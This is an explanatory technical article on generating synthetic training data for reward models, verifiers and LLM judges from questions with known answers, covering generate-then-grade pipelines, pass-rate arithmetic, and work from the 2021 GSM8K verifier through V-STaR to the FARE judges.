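# Generating synthetic training data for reward and verifier models from multiple generators

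## How questions with known answers become training data for judge models

A judge model, today usually a large language model (LLM), is trained to evaluate another model's responses. The term covers reward models, whose scores or preferences help train a model or select its responses; verifiers, which classify responses as correct or incorrect; and LLM judges, which are general language models that write a verdict, often after a short critique.

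Developers use judge models in three ways. First, they sample the same model many times on one problem and keep the response that the judge rates highest. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) treats this as a main way to turn extra computation at the time of use into better answers. Second, they use the judge's output to reward a model during reinforcement learning, so the judge's output determines which responses the model becomes more likely to give. Third, they use judges to grade tests, especially when the answers are too free-form for a simple script to mark.

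Training a judge model requires examples, each with a question, one or more responses and the right verdict. People can supply the verdicts, but this is expensive. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, point out that hard tasks such as coding and mathematics need expert annotators, and that the annotations become outdated because they concern the responses of older, weaker models. Crowd workers are cheaper but less reliable on these tasks. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that crowd workers under time pressure may favour the longer or more plausible response over the correct one.

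Open collections of human verdicts are often small. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites with users' votes, and reports no known larger open collection of its kind. Larger datasets rely on models for most of their labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million preference pairs, but human annotators worked only in a first stage that gathered about one million pairs, and models labelled part of those too. A table of open judges in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes one trained on 20,000 human votes and another trained on 300,000 evaluations by GPT-3.5.

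Developers can replace human verdicts in several ways. They can use a stronger model's verdicts, or they can make one response worse on purpose. Wang and colleagues do the latter by having a model answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. This section covers another method, which starts from questions with known correct answers.

### Three forms of judging

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, distinguish five evaluation tasks, of which three matter most for data of this kind.

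- In pairwise comparison the judge receives a question and two responses, and picks the better one.
- In reference-based verification it receives a question, one response and a reference answer, and determines whether the response is correct in the light of that reference.
- In reference-free verification it receives only the question and the response.

The two remaining tasks are finding the faulty step in a solution and scoring a response from 1 to 5. A known final answer does not directly provide labels for either.

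Reference-based verification is nearly trivial for whole numbers. It is harder when the reference is "2 hours" and the response ends in "120 minutes", an example V and colleagues use to show how fixed rules miss equivalent answers. Reference-free verification is a different kind of problem, since the judge has to assess the mathematics or the facts without a reference answer. In a typical prompt, from *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the verifier sees a geometry problem and a proposed solution, and must reply with one word, Yes or No. The correct reply is Yes exactly when the final number in the solution matches the known answer, which the verifier never sees.

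Developers use known answers to build the judge's training data, but the trained judge evaluates responses without them, so it can also be used on questions that have no known answer.

### From one question to finished examples

Xu and colleagues call the procedure generate-then-grade. It has five steps: take a question and its answer, sample responses, extract and grade the final answers, group the responses by correctness, and form training examples. An invented arithmetic problem can illustrate these steps.

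The process starts with a seed dataset, which is a set of questions with known correct answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses two seed datasets. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from fields as different as law and physics. For example, a seed dataset might contain the question "A bakery fills 7 trays with 18 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls are left?" with the known answer 67.

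The developer samples responses to each question from models called generators. Each generator receives the question inside a prompt template, which is fixed wording such as "Solve the problem step by step and put the final answer on the last line." The developer also sets a sampling temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the generator's probabilities over the next token (a word or piece of a word). If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the generator always takes the most likely token, so asking it the same question twenty times gives essentially the same response each time.

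In the example, three generators A, B and C each write two responses, one at low temperature and one at high, under two templates.

A response may run to pages, so the final answer must be extracted before a grader can compare it with the known answer and assign a label. Templates often make extraction easier, as in *FUSE* (2026), where the template includes an instruction to enclose the final result in answer tags. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds of grader: an exact string match; Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent; a language model that sees the question, the known answer and the extracted answer and replies yes or no; and, for programming tasks, a run of the generated code against test cases.

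The language-model grader does the same work as a reference-based verifier. One judge can thus label the data for the next.

| Response | Temperature | Template | Text of the response | Extracted answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | plain | 18 × 7 = 126, and 126 − 59 = 67. | 67 | correct |
| A2 | 1.0 | step by step | Seven trays of 18 make 126. Selling 59 leaves 67 rolls. | 67 | correct |
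| B1 | 0.2 | step by step | 18 × 7 = 116. Then 116 − 59 = 67. | 67 | correct |
| B2 | 1.0 | plain | 18 × 7 = 126, and 126 − 59 = 77. | 77 | incorrect |
| C1 | 0.2 | plain | 18 + 7 = 25, and 59 − 25 = 34. | 34 | incorrect |
| C2 | 1.0 | step by step | There are 126 rolls. The bakery sells 59, so the answer is 59. | 59 | incorrect |

B1 contains two mistakes that cancel out, but the grader still labels it correct because the label covers only the final answer. The label also doesn't record which response a person would prefer. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which covers judges for models that handle both images and text, states this caveat explicitly for pairs that come from known answers.

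Grouping the example's responses by correctness gives three correct responses (A1, A2, B1) and three incorrect ones (B2, C1, C2). If all six had been correct, or all six incorrect, the question could not have produced any pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. It could still have produced verification examples, but they would all have had the same label.

**Form the training examples.** A verification example is a question and one response, with the label correct or incorrect. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) writes it as a triplet (*x*, *y*, *c*), where *x* is the question, *y* the response, and *c* is 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. A pairwise example combines a question with one correct and one incorrect response, and the label identifies the better one. Here are three finished examples from the bakery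 question:

- *Reference-free verification.* Input: the question and B2. Target: incorrect.
- *Reference-based verification.* Input: the question, the known answer 67, and B2. Target: incorrect.
- *Pairwise comparison.* Input: the question, B2 in first place and A1 in second place. Target: the second response.

Judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. Wang and colleagues therefore randomise the order within each pair, so that a judge can't do well by always choosing the first answer. A developer can also include each pair in both orders.

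With *c* correct and *w* incorrect responses there are *c* × *w* possible pairs, so the bakery question yields 3 × 3 = 9. It also yields six reference-free verification examples, and six more with the reference attached. Only one of the nine pairs, B1 with B2, has both responses from the same generator. Of the other eight, four pair A with C, two pair A with B, and two pair B with C. Singh and colleagues would keep only B1 with B2, because they build each pair from a single generator. They are concerned that a judge might otherwise learn to recognise a generator's style instead of checking correctness.

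The training method depends on the type of judge. A verifier that outputs a probability *v* of correctness can learn from verification examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss −[*c* log *v* + (1 − *c*) log(1 − *v*)], where *c* is again the 0-or-1 label. The verifier in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) learns this way from 16 responses to each training question. A reward model that gives each response a score *r* can learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues use. Training raises the probability that the better response wins, which Bradley–Terry defines as σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋), where *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the scores of the better and the worse response and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

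Some judges write a critique before giving a verdict, but the data contain only the correct verdict, with no critique to train on. Wang and colleagues supply the critiques by sampling several judgements from a model, discarding those whose verdict disagrees with the label, and training on one of the rest.

The same five steps can produce a test instead of training data. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from responses to hard questions, using the known answers to label each response correct or incorrect.

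### Pass rate and the supply of pairs

The pass rate is the probability that one sampled response from a given generator is correct, either on one question or averaged over a dataset. Singh and colleagues call it pass@1 and estimate it by sampling 20 responses to each question and taking the share that match the known answer. In the bakery example, the estimates are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, although two samples each are far too few for a reliable estimate.

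The number of pairs a question can supply depends on its pass rate. If a generator writes *k* independent responses, each correct with probability *p*, the expected number of pairs is *k*(*k* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). With 20 responses, that is 95 pairs at a pass rate of 0.5, about 34 at either 0.1 or 0.9, and fewer than 4 at 0.99. The probability of getting at least one pair, which requires both a correct and an incorrect response, is 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For 20 responses at a pass rate of 0.99, this is only about 18 per cent.

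A generator's average score over a dataset can hide how many questions will yield pairs. A generator that scores 0.5 overall might solve every question half the time, which is ideal for making pairs, or it might always solve half of the questions and never solve the rest, which yields no single-generator pairs. Using several generators eases the problem, because a question that is too easy for one may be about right for another.

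### Variety in questions and variety in responses

Singh and colleagues describe a judge's input as a draw from two distributions. The question distribution covers subject and difficulty, such as school arithmetic, olympiad problems or contract law. The response distribution covers how models answer, including style, typical mistakes and the habits of a model family. A pairwise judge's input is one question and two responses, which they write as Q × R × R.

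The generator, the temperature and the prompt template all affect R. Another generator writes in a different style and, with luck, makes different mistakes. Raising the temperature makes the same generator sample less likely continuations, which sometimes lead to errors it seldom makes otherwise. A new template can change the layout or length of a response, or whether it shows any working. None of these changes adds a new question to the seed dataset, so a thousand more responses to the bakery problem would all still answer the same question.

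The separation is not perfect, because the choice of generator also affects which questions remain after the grouping step. A strong generator answers easy questions correctly every time and a weak one fails hard questions every time, so those questions drop out of the pairwise data.

### What the data have to get right

The responses in the training data should resemble those the judge will assess in use. This is simple to arrange when the judge serves a single generator. The verifier in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* chooses among one generator's responses, and its training responses come from that generator, sampled in the same way. A general-purpose judge has to assess responses from many models, including some that do not exist yet when its developers assemble the data. Xu and colleagues use a varied set of generators for this reason, because they expect training on many kinds of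 response to make the judge better at assessing unfamiliar ones. Experiments are needed to show whether it does, and which generators, temperatures and templates help.

The labels should also be correct. If the extraction step takes "67 rolls" from A2 and an exact-match grader compares it with "67", the grader marks A2 incorrect. The question then yields eight pairs instead of nine, and two of the eight train the judge to prefer one correct answer to another. Adding generators or templates makes such errors more likely, because each can introduce another way of writing the same answer that the grader has to recognise.

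## The 2021 grade-school maths verifier and its successors with one generator

The standard recipe for training a verifier from known answers comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). The team wanted to improve GPT-3's poor performance on arithmetic word problems. GPT-3 writes a solution token by token and cannot revise earlier tokens, so an early mistake usually ruins the rest of the solution. Further training on worked solutions, called fine-tuning, helped only slowly. The team roughly extrapolated that a fine-tuned model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems, while the largest GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹. They therefore let the model try each problem many times and trained a second model, the verifier, to choose among the attempts.

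Their seed dataset was GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 problems by human writers, some 7,500 of them for training. Each takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The recipe has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the training problems and their worked solutions for two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to every training problem at temperature 0.7, and label each one by its final answer alone.
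3. Train a separate verifier for one epoch on the labelled solutions, to predict the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions from the same generator and return the one with the highest verifier score.

Step 2 yields about 750,000 verification examples, all from one generator at one temperature. Some solutions with faulty reasoning count as correct, like B1 in the bakery example. A later section covers this problem.

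The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, and by default the two are the same size. It outputs a probability after every token of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier with a single prediction at the end learned faster at first but soon overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They also kept the generator and the verifier separate to limit overfitting, because the generator would otherwise have trained for longer than they wanted.

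### The gain, and how many problems it took

On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equate this to a thirtyfold increase in model size. The smaller system had 100 attempts at each problem, so the extra sampling used up part of the computation saved by its smaller size. In its summary, OpenAI reports that the system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3. It also reports that the system solved 55 per cent of a set of test problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent on the same problems.

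With few training problems, verification brought no benefit over fine-tuning. The team attributes this to the verifier memorising the correct final answer to each training problem before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers overtook fine-tuning with fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones needed, although the curve for the larger verifiers comes from a single run and the other curves average three.

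This is an early sign that varied responses cannot replace varied questions. Every training problem came with 100 solutions, whatever the size of the training set, but these did not make up for having too few problems.

### Why the generator trained for only two epochs

Cobbe and colleagues tracked a 6-billion-parameter generator over 100 epochs with two measures. Test@1 is the share of test problems the model solves with one answer at temperature 0, and test@100 is the share it solves at least once in 100 attempts at temperature 0.7. Test@1 rose almost without interruption, but test@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

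Repeated passes over the same data made the model better at solving problems, but they also made it overconfident and its 100 attempts more alike, so it became a worse source of verifier data. If all 100 solutions to a problem follow the same path, the verifier learns little more from them than it would from one. Variety also matters at test time, because a verifier can choose a correct solution only if at least one candidate is correct.

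The team based its choice of two epochs on the generator's coverage of correct solutions, not on a comparison of verifiers trained on data from generators at different stages of training. It did vary the sampling temperature, and found that using 1.0 instead of 0.7 made a negligible difference.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the two model sizes independently and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This is partly to be expected, since a larger generator offers more correct candidates to choose from. But verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one generator's solutions apart. If so, the same heuristics may not work on another generator's solutions.

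The verifier also misjudged some solutions from its own generator. With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved as the number of candidate solutions per problem rose to 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to rare incorrect solutions that receive very high scores, which a larger sample is more likely to contain.

### Several stages of one model

The 2021 verifier was trained on solutions from a generator frozen at one point in its training. Sampling from several points is a modest way to make the data more varied. *TinyGSM* (2023), a project on small language models that solve GSM8K problems, took verifier data from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at 1,000, 6,000 and 12,000 training steps. Accuracy with the resulting verifier was 81.5 per cent, against 78.9 per cent with data from a single checkpoint. Including the worse solutions that early checkpoints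 write improved the verifier. The data also mixed temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which *TinyGSM* credits with part of the benefit, but the 2.6-point gain comes from using several checkpoints.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) made the changing generator part of the method. It builds on self-improvement methods, which train a model on whichever of its own solutions reach the known answer and discard the rest. V-STaR also keeps the incorrect solutions, to train the verifier. In each of three rounds, the current generator writes 16 solutions per training question. The method adds the correct ones to the next generator's training data and all 16 to the verifier's.

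V-STaR also changes the form of the examples. Where the 2021 recipe used verification examples, Hosseini and colleagues used pairwise examples and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO the verifier is itself a language model, and a solution *y* to a question *x* receives the training score

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [*V*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y* | *x*)],

where *V* is the probability that the verifier would write *y*, *G* is the same probability under the fine-tuned model from which the verifier started, and β is a constant. Training raises σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋), as in the Bradley–Terry model, so correct solutions become more probable relative to incorrect ones. At test time the verifier ranks the candidates by *V*(*y* | *x*).

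The team fine-tuned LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks where test cases replace a known answer. Choosing among 64 candidates, V-STaR improved accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming over earlier self-improvement and verification methods. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a 2021-style verifier on the same data as a single-round DPO verifier. On GSM8K, the 2021-style verifier gained nothing from more than four candidates. Both verifiers used low-rank adapters, which train only a small set of added weights, so the comparison may not hold for full training.

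The baseline most relevant to the choice of generators used one round and took all 48 solutions per question from the first generator. The three-round version did better with the same number of samples, but its final generator was also better, so the improvement can't be credited to the verifier data alone. On MBPP the team plotted the two contributions separately and found larger gains from successive verifiers than from successive generators. But each later verifier had more data than the one before, and some of that data came from a generator closer to the one it would judge. Either difference could explain the gain, and the experiment does not separate them from the effect of variety among generators. A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3 points.

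### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers described so far output a number without an explanation. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a step-by-step check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". Because the written check varies between samples, they sampled 32 checks of each solution and averaged the scores.

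For training, the team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of GSM8K solutions and, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, kept only those whose verdict matched the label. That filter is weak on its own, since a check with a guessed verdict passes half the time. They therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution, which made errors easier to find and clearly improved the trained verifier. The verifier never received the reference solution.

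Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the GSM8K solutions, and the verifiers were smaller models from Google's Gemma family. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among Gemini's solutions, the share of GSM8K test problems solved rose from 73 to 93.4 per cent. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28 to 44.6 per cent. On college mathematics questions, it reached 56.1 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for a conventional verifier that outputs only a score.

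The last two results concern new questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro again wrote the candidate solutions for the college questions, so the mathematics was harder but the generator was the same. In the notation of the previous section, the test changed Q but not the source of R.

### An early test on other generators

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, did change the generator. They mainly studied model-induced process supervision (MiPS), which labels the individual steps of a solution without human help. For each step, a model completes the solution many times from that point, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. For comparison, they trained a verifier on whole solutions, labelled by whether the final answer was correct, as in the 2021 work.

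In the transfer test, Google's PaLM 2-S wrote all the training solutions and was also the starting point for the verifiers. For GSM8K, the team used 5,000 training problems with 32 solutions each, sampled at temperature 0.7. They then applied the verifiers to solutions from PaLM 2-S and from two stronger generators, PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results are percentages of problems solved, averaged over five verifiers trained with different random seeds. Majority vote takes the most common final answer, without a verifier. It does not apply to programs, which have no single final answer to count.

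| Test set and generator | No verifier | Majority vote | Whole-solution verifier | Step-level verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-S | 61.6 | 78.7 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 80.7 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| MBPP, PaLM 2-S | 41.7 | n/a | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| MBPP, PaLM 2-L | 42.4 | n/a | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2 | n/a | 67.6 | 68.2 |

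For MBPP, the last column uses the scores of the final three steps only, which worked better there than using all of them.

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the verifier had not learned something overly specific to the generator of its training data. The table supports a weaker claim. Both verifiers helped every generator, so at least some of what they learned from PaLM 2-S applied to the others. It is harder to tell how much effectiveness they lost on those other generators. On GSM8K the whole-solution verifier beat majority vote by 10.8 points on PaLM 2-S's own solutions, by 2.7 on PaLM 2-L's and by 1.8 on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. On MBPP it added 15.1 points for PaLM 2-S and 14.2 for the related PaLM 2-L, but only 1.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or seven of the 500 test problems.

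These declines might mean that the verifier judges unfamiliar solutions less well, or only that stronger generators leave less room for improvement. Telling these explanations apart would require a second verifier trained on the stronger generator's own solutions, which the team did not train. Later work on weak and strong generators, covered in its own section, includes that control. The MiPS test also used only one training generator, so it cannot show whether a verifier trained on several would have transferred better.

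### What remains of the recipe in 2026

Some current work closely follows the 2021 method on a much smaller scale. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) concerns models that fill in blocks of text over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its main verifier learns from four samples for each of 2,000 GSM8K training questions, about a hundredth of the 2021 quantity. With this verifier, the system corrected 154 wrong answers on the GSM8K test set and made 20 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 68.7 to 78.8 per cent.

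*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a more elaborate verifier on the same foundation. The verifier plans a series of checks, carries them out over several turns, runs Python code where a calculation needs it, and then gives a verdict of true or false. It works both forwards from the problem's premises and backwards from the conclusion, and the final score averages the two.

The questions come from three public mathematics collections, including DeepScaleR. The team sampled eight solutions per question, labelled them against the known answer, and dropped every question whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. By the arithmetic of the previous section, this removes about 43 per cent of questions with a pass rate of 0.9 and 92 per cent of those at 0.99. Cobbe and colleagues did not use such a filter. It is useful even for a verifier that judges one solution at a time,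 because when all of a question's solutions have the same label, the verifier can predict that label from the question alone.

A language model then wrote multi-turn checks of the remaining solutions, and the team kept those whose verdict matched the label, much as in *Generative Verifiers*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 of these checks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 50,000 further samples, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that agreed with the label and −1 otherwise. The method therefore still uses the final-answer label of 2021 to select the questions, filter the written checks and set the reward.

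The recipe also still uses a single generator. The appendix on data construction names only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source of the training solutions. The same model wrote the 128 candidates per problem for the main tests, at temperature 1.0. It has 7 billion parameters, and the reported figures imply that it solves about 81 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt. According to the 2021 extrapolation, reaching roughly that level would take 10¹⁶ parameters.

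When choosing among all 128 candidates, the trained verifier scored 79.0 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 72.4 for untrained Qwen3-4B. The difference was much smaller on GSM8K, at 93.3 against 92.2 per cent, and another team's step-level reward model beat both with 95.4. The training data explains only part of these differences, because prompting the untrained model to follow the same checking procedure already produced some of the improvement.

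Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tested their verifier on answers from another generator, Qwen3-8B. On programming problems, the verifier's verdicts were right 70.9 per cent of the time, against 57.1 per cent for untrained Qwen3-4B. On 150 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the figures were 66 and 40 per cent. These results suggest that the checking procedure is useful outside mathematics. But the tests changed the subject matter along with the generator, and for the factual questions the verifier used web search instead of Python. They therefore cannot show how well a verifier trained on one model's solutions judges another model's solutions to the same kind of problem.

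## FARE: twelve generators, mixed templates and mixed temperatures

Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators (FARE) are a pair of judge models that learned from twelve generators, whereas each verifier in the previous section learned from a single generator or successive versions of one. Salesforce AI Research released the work in October 2025, and Xu and colleagues published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. FARE-8B has 8 billion parameters, and FARE-20B has 20 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token. Both models handle all five evaluation tasks from the first section, including step-level evaluation, where the judge looks for the faulty step in a solution.

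### Where the 2.5 million examples came from

About 1.4 million of the 2.5 million training examples came from existing datasets with verdicts by people or strong language models. Xu and colleagues mostly chose datasets from 2024 or later, which contain responses from newer models. Preference datasets, which hold a better and a worse response to the same prompt, convert directly into pairwise examples. In subjects with objectively correct answers, the team also used the better responses as correct or reference answers for verification and the worse ones as incorrect answers. They wrote an evaluation rubric by hand for each dataset. Some conversions changed the task. For instance, SWERank is a dataset for training code search, but the FARE version trains the judge to decide whether a given function needs editing to resolve a user's request.

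This collection contained few verification examples, its pairwise examples were mostly about chat, and it lacked the harder questions that developers had begun to use for reinforcement learning. The team created the remaining 1.1 million or so examples to fill these gaps. They used generate-then-grade for reasoning questions and a program that inserts errors into correct tool calls.

### Six seed datasets and twelve generators

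Generate-then-grade used six seed datasets. DeepScaleR and MATH contain math problems. FOLIO tests first-order logic in ordinary language, ReClor tests logical reasoning about short passages, and SynLogic has synthetic logic problems with checkable answers. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require unstated steps.

A "correct" label from StrategyQA is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than one from DeepScaleR. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a response with worthless reasoning still matches the known answer about half the time. Such a response matches much less often on a DeepScaleR olympiad problem, where the answer is a number or an expression.

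Xu and colleagues name all twelve generators:

| Developer | Generators |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B, Mistral-Small 24B |
| Google | Gemma 3 12B |

The FARE paper counts six model families but lists models from only five developers, and it doesn't explain the count. The pool includes both weak and strong models. Some answer fairly directly, while reasoning models such as QwQ first work through a problem at length.

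For each seed question, the team drew a prompt template at random from a preset list. They then sampled up to 20 responses at varying temperatures, such as 0.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and graded and grouped them using the steps in the first section.

If the template is drawn once per question and given to all generators, both responses in any pair follow the same formatting instructions, so a judge cannot use those instructions to tell which response is better. The bakery example in the first section lacks this protection because it mixes templates within one question. If the step-by-step template led to more correct answers there, a judge could learn to favour visible steps. The description of FARE would also fit a fresh draw for each generator, which would remove the protection.

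Temperature varies within a question, and any variety among a generator's responses to the same prompt must come from temperatures above 0.0.

The team say they mixed templates and temperatures to increase diversity. For the mix of generators, they cite the study by Singh and colleagues on weak and strong generators, which has its own section below. They report no measurement of the resulting data's diversity.

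### What the description leaves open

Another team could not rebuild this dataset from the published description. Xu and colleagues do not give the number or wording of their templates, and their list of temperatures ends in an ellipsis. They do not specify the grader, although string matching and a language model would label some responses differently. They list their datasets without the number of examples from each.

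The most important missing detail is whether "up to 20 responses" means 20 in total or 20 from each generator, because the two readings allow very different pairs.

Suppose a question receives 20 responses, spread as evenly as possible over the twelve generators, so that eight generators write two responses each and four write one. If half the responses are correct, there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. At most eight of these pairs have both responses from the same generator, so at least 92 compare two different generators.

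With 20 responses from each generator, a question has up to 240 responses, and a single generator could supply as many as 100 pairs. The team could therefore have avoided mixed pairs, as Singh and colleagues do, but the description is consistent with either approach. The team also doesn't report matching the two responses in a pair by length or style. If GPT-4.1 wrote most of the correct responses and Ministral-8B most of the incorrect ones, a judge could score well on the training pairs by recognising GPT-4.1's style. A later section covers an experiment on this risk.

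Xu and colleagues published two of the judge's prompts in the model card for FARE-8B, which they released for research use only, and more in the paper's appendix. These prompts specify how to judge some awkward cases, such as response B1 in the bakery example, whose two mistakes cancelled out. In reference-based verification, FARE is instructed to compare only the final answers and ignore errors in the reasoning, so B1 is correct by definition. In pairwise comparison, if both responses contain inaccuracies, the judge must choose the one that arrives at the correct response. The label therefore agrees with the instructions. The appendix has no equivalent prompt for reference-free verification, where a response like B1 causes the most trouble.

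### Errors that a program inserts

Tool calls needed a different method. A tool call is a model's request to an outside program, such as a weather service, and must follow a strict format. Xu and colleagues listed common errors in such calls, including missing arguments, arguments of the wrong type and malformed JSON (a standard text format for structured data). They then wrote a program to insert these errors into correct calls.

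In an invented example, the correct call is get_weather(city="Oslo", days=3). The program could replace 3 with "three", leave out the city, add an argument that the weather service does not accept, or delete the closing bracket. The original and altered calls form one pairwise example when used together and two verification examples when used separately.

This method has two advantages over sampling. The label is almost certainly right, because the program introduced the error itself. The two calls are also otherwise identical, so the judge can't use a generator's style to tell them apart. But the judge trains only on the errors in the developers' list, and an ordinary format checker would catch many of those. None of the errors the team names would produce a correctly formatted call to the wrong tool.

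### Self-Taught Evaluators and its single generator

*Self-Taught Evaluators*, which Wang and colleagues published a year before FARE, also produced worse responses on purpose, by having a language model answer a slightly altered instruction. It used 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. One model, Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct, wrote both responses to every prompt.

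The method needs no known answers, so it works on open-ended prompts. But if Mixtral makes a serious mistake on the original instruction, both responses are bad, and the method still labels one of them as better.

The team trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. In each round they sampled 15 judgements per pair, filtered them by verdict, and fine-tuned the original Llama model on the result. After five rounds its score on RewardBench, a test of pairwise judges, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. Most of the gain came from difficult chat (58.9 to 84.2) and safety (69.2 to 91.5). Reasoning improved only from 78.5 to 81.0, even though all the training prompts were reasoning prompts. The same Llama model reached 86.7 in that category after training on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Reasoning may have improved less because the synthetic pairs train a judge to notice when a response answers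 the wrong question, which is a different skill from finding a mistake in an attempt at the right one.

In a side experiment that fits this explanation, Wang and colleagues built pairs from GSM8K by generate-then-grade with a single generator. One round of fine-tuning on these pairs raised the reasoning score to 83.0, compared with 81.6 for the WildChat reasoning prompts, but the overall score was lower (79.3 against 83.5). The questions differed as well as the method of making pairs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

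Xu and colleagues criticise this approach because it uses a fixed generator and fewer than 25,000 seed questions and cannot produce step-level examples. They cite earlier evaluations in which a judge trained on more data with a simpler method generalised better. That comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety.

### How FARE learned from the examples

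For each training example, the current version of the judge writes four critiques with verdicts, at temperature 0.9. Xu and colleagues randomly keep one whose verdict matches the label, and discard the example if none does. They fine-tune the judge on these critiques, then move on to a new batch. Each round continues from the latest version of the judge, unlike in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The batches held 50,000 examples for FARE-8B and 250,000 for FARE-20B, which works out to roughly 50 and 10 rounds, respectively.

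If each verdict matches the label with probability *a*, an example survives with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴. A judge that picks at random between two responses would still keep 94 per cent of pairwise examples, so the filter discards few examples when the judge is merely uncertain. It discards more when the label is wrong, since a wrongly labelled pair has only a 34 per cent chance of surviving if the judge reaches the true verdict 90 per cent of the time. But a correctly labelled pair has the same chance if it is so misleading that the judge gets it right only one time in ten.

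The team removed the critique from 40 per cent of the examples for FARE-8B and 60 per cent for FARE-20B, so that the judge also learned to give a verdict directly. They sorted each batch so that training began with the examples on which all four verdicts were right.

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. FARE-8B started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, because the team found the post-trained version hard to train further. They first trained the base version on one round of judgements from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and they call the result the cold-start model.

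### Results against the starting models

Comparing each judge with its own starting model gives the best measure of what the training added. All the figures are percentages. For the first three tests, Xu and colleagues report consistent accuracy, where a judgement is correct only if the judge gets it right with the two responses in both orders. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | Cold-start 8B | FARE-8B |
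|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (pairs, both orders) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench (pairs, both orders) | 50.5 | 57.1 | 40.6 | 51.1 |
| When2Call (pairs about tool use, both orders) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| PPE Correctness (pairs, one order) | 71.7 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
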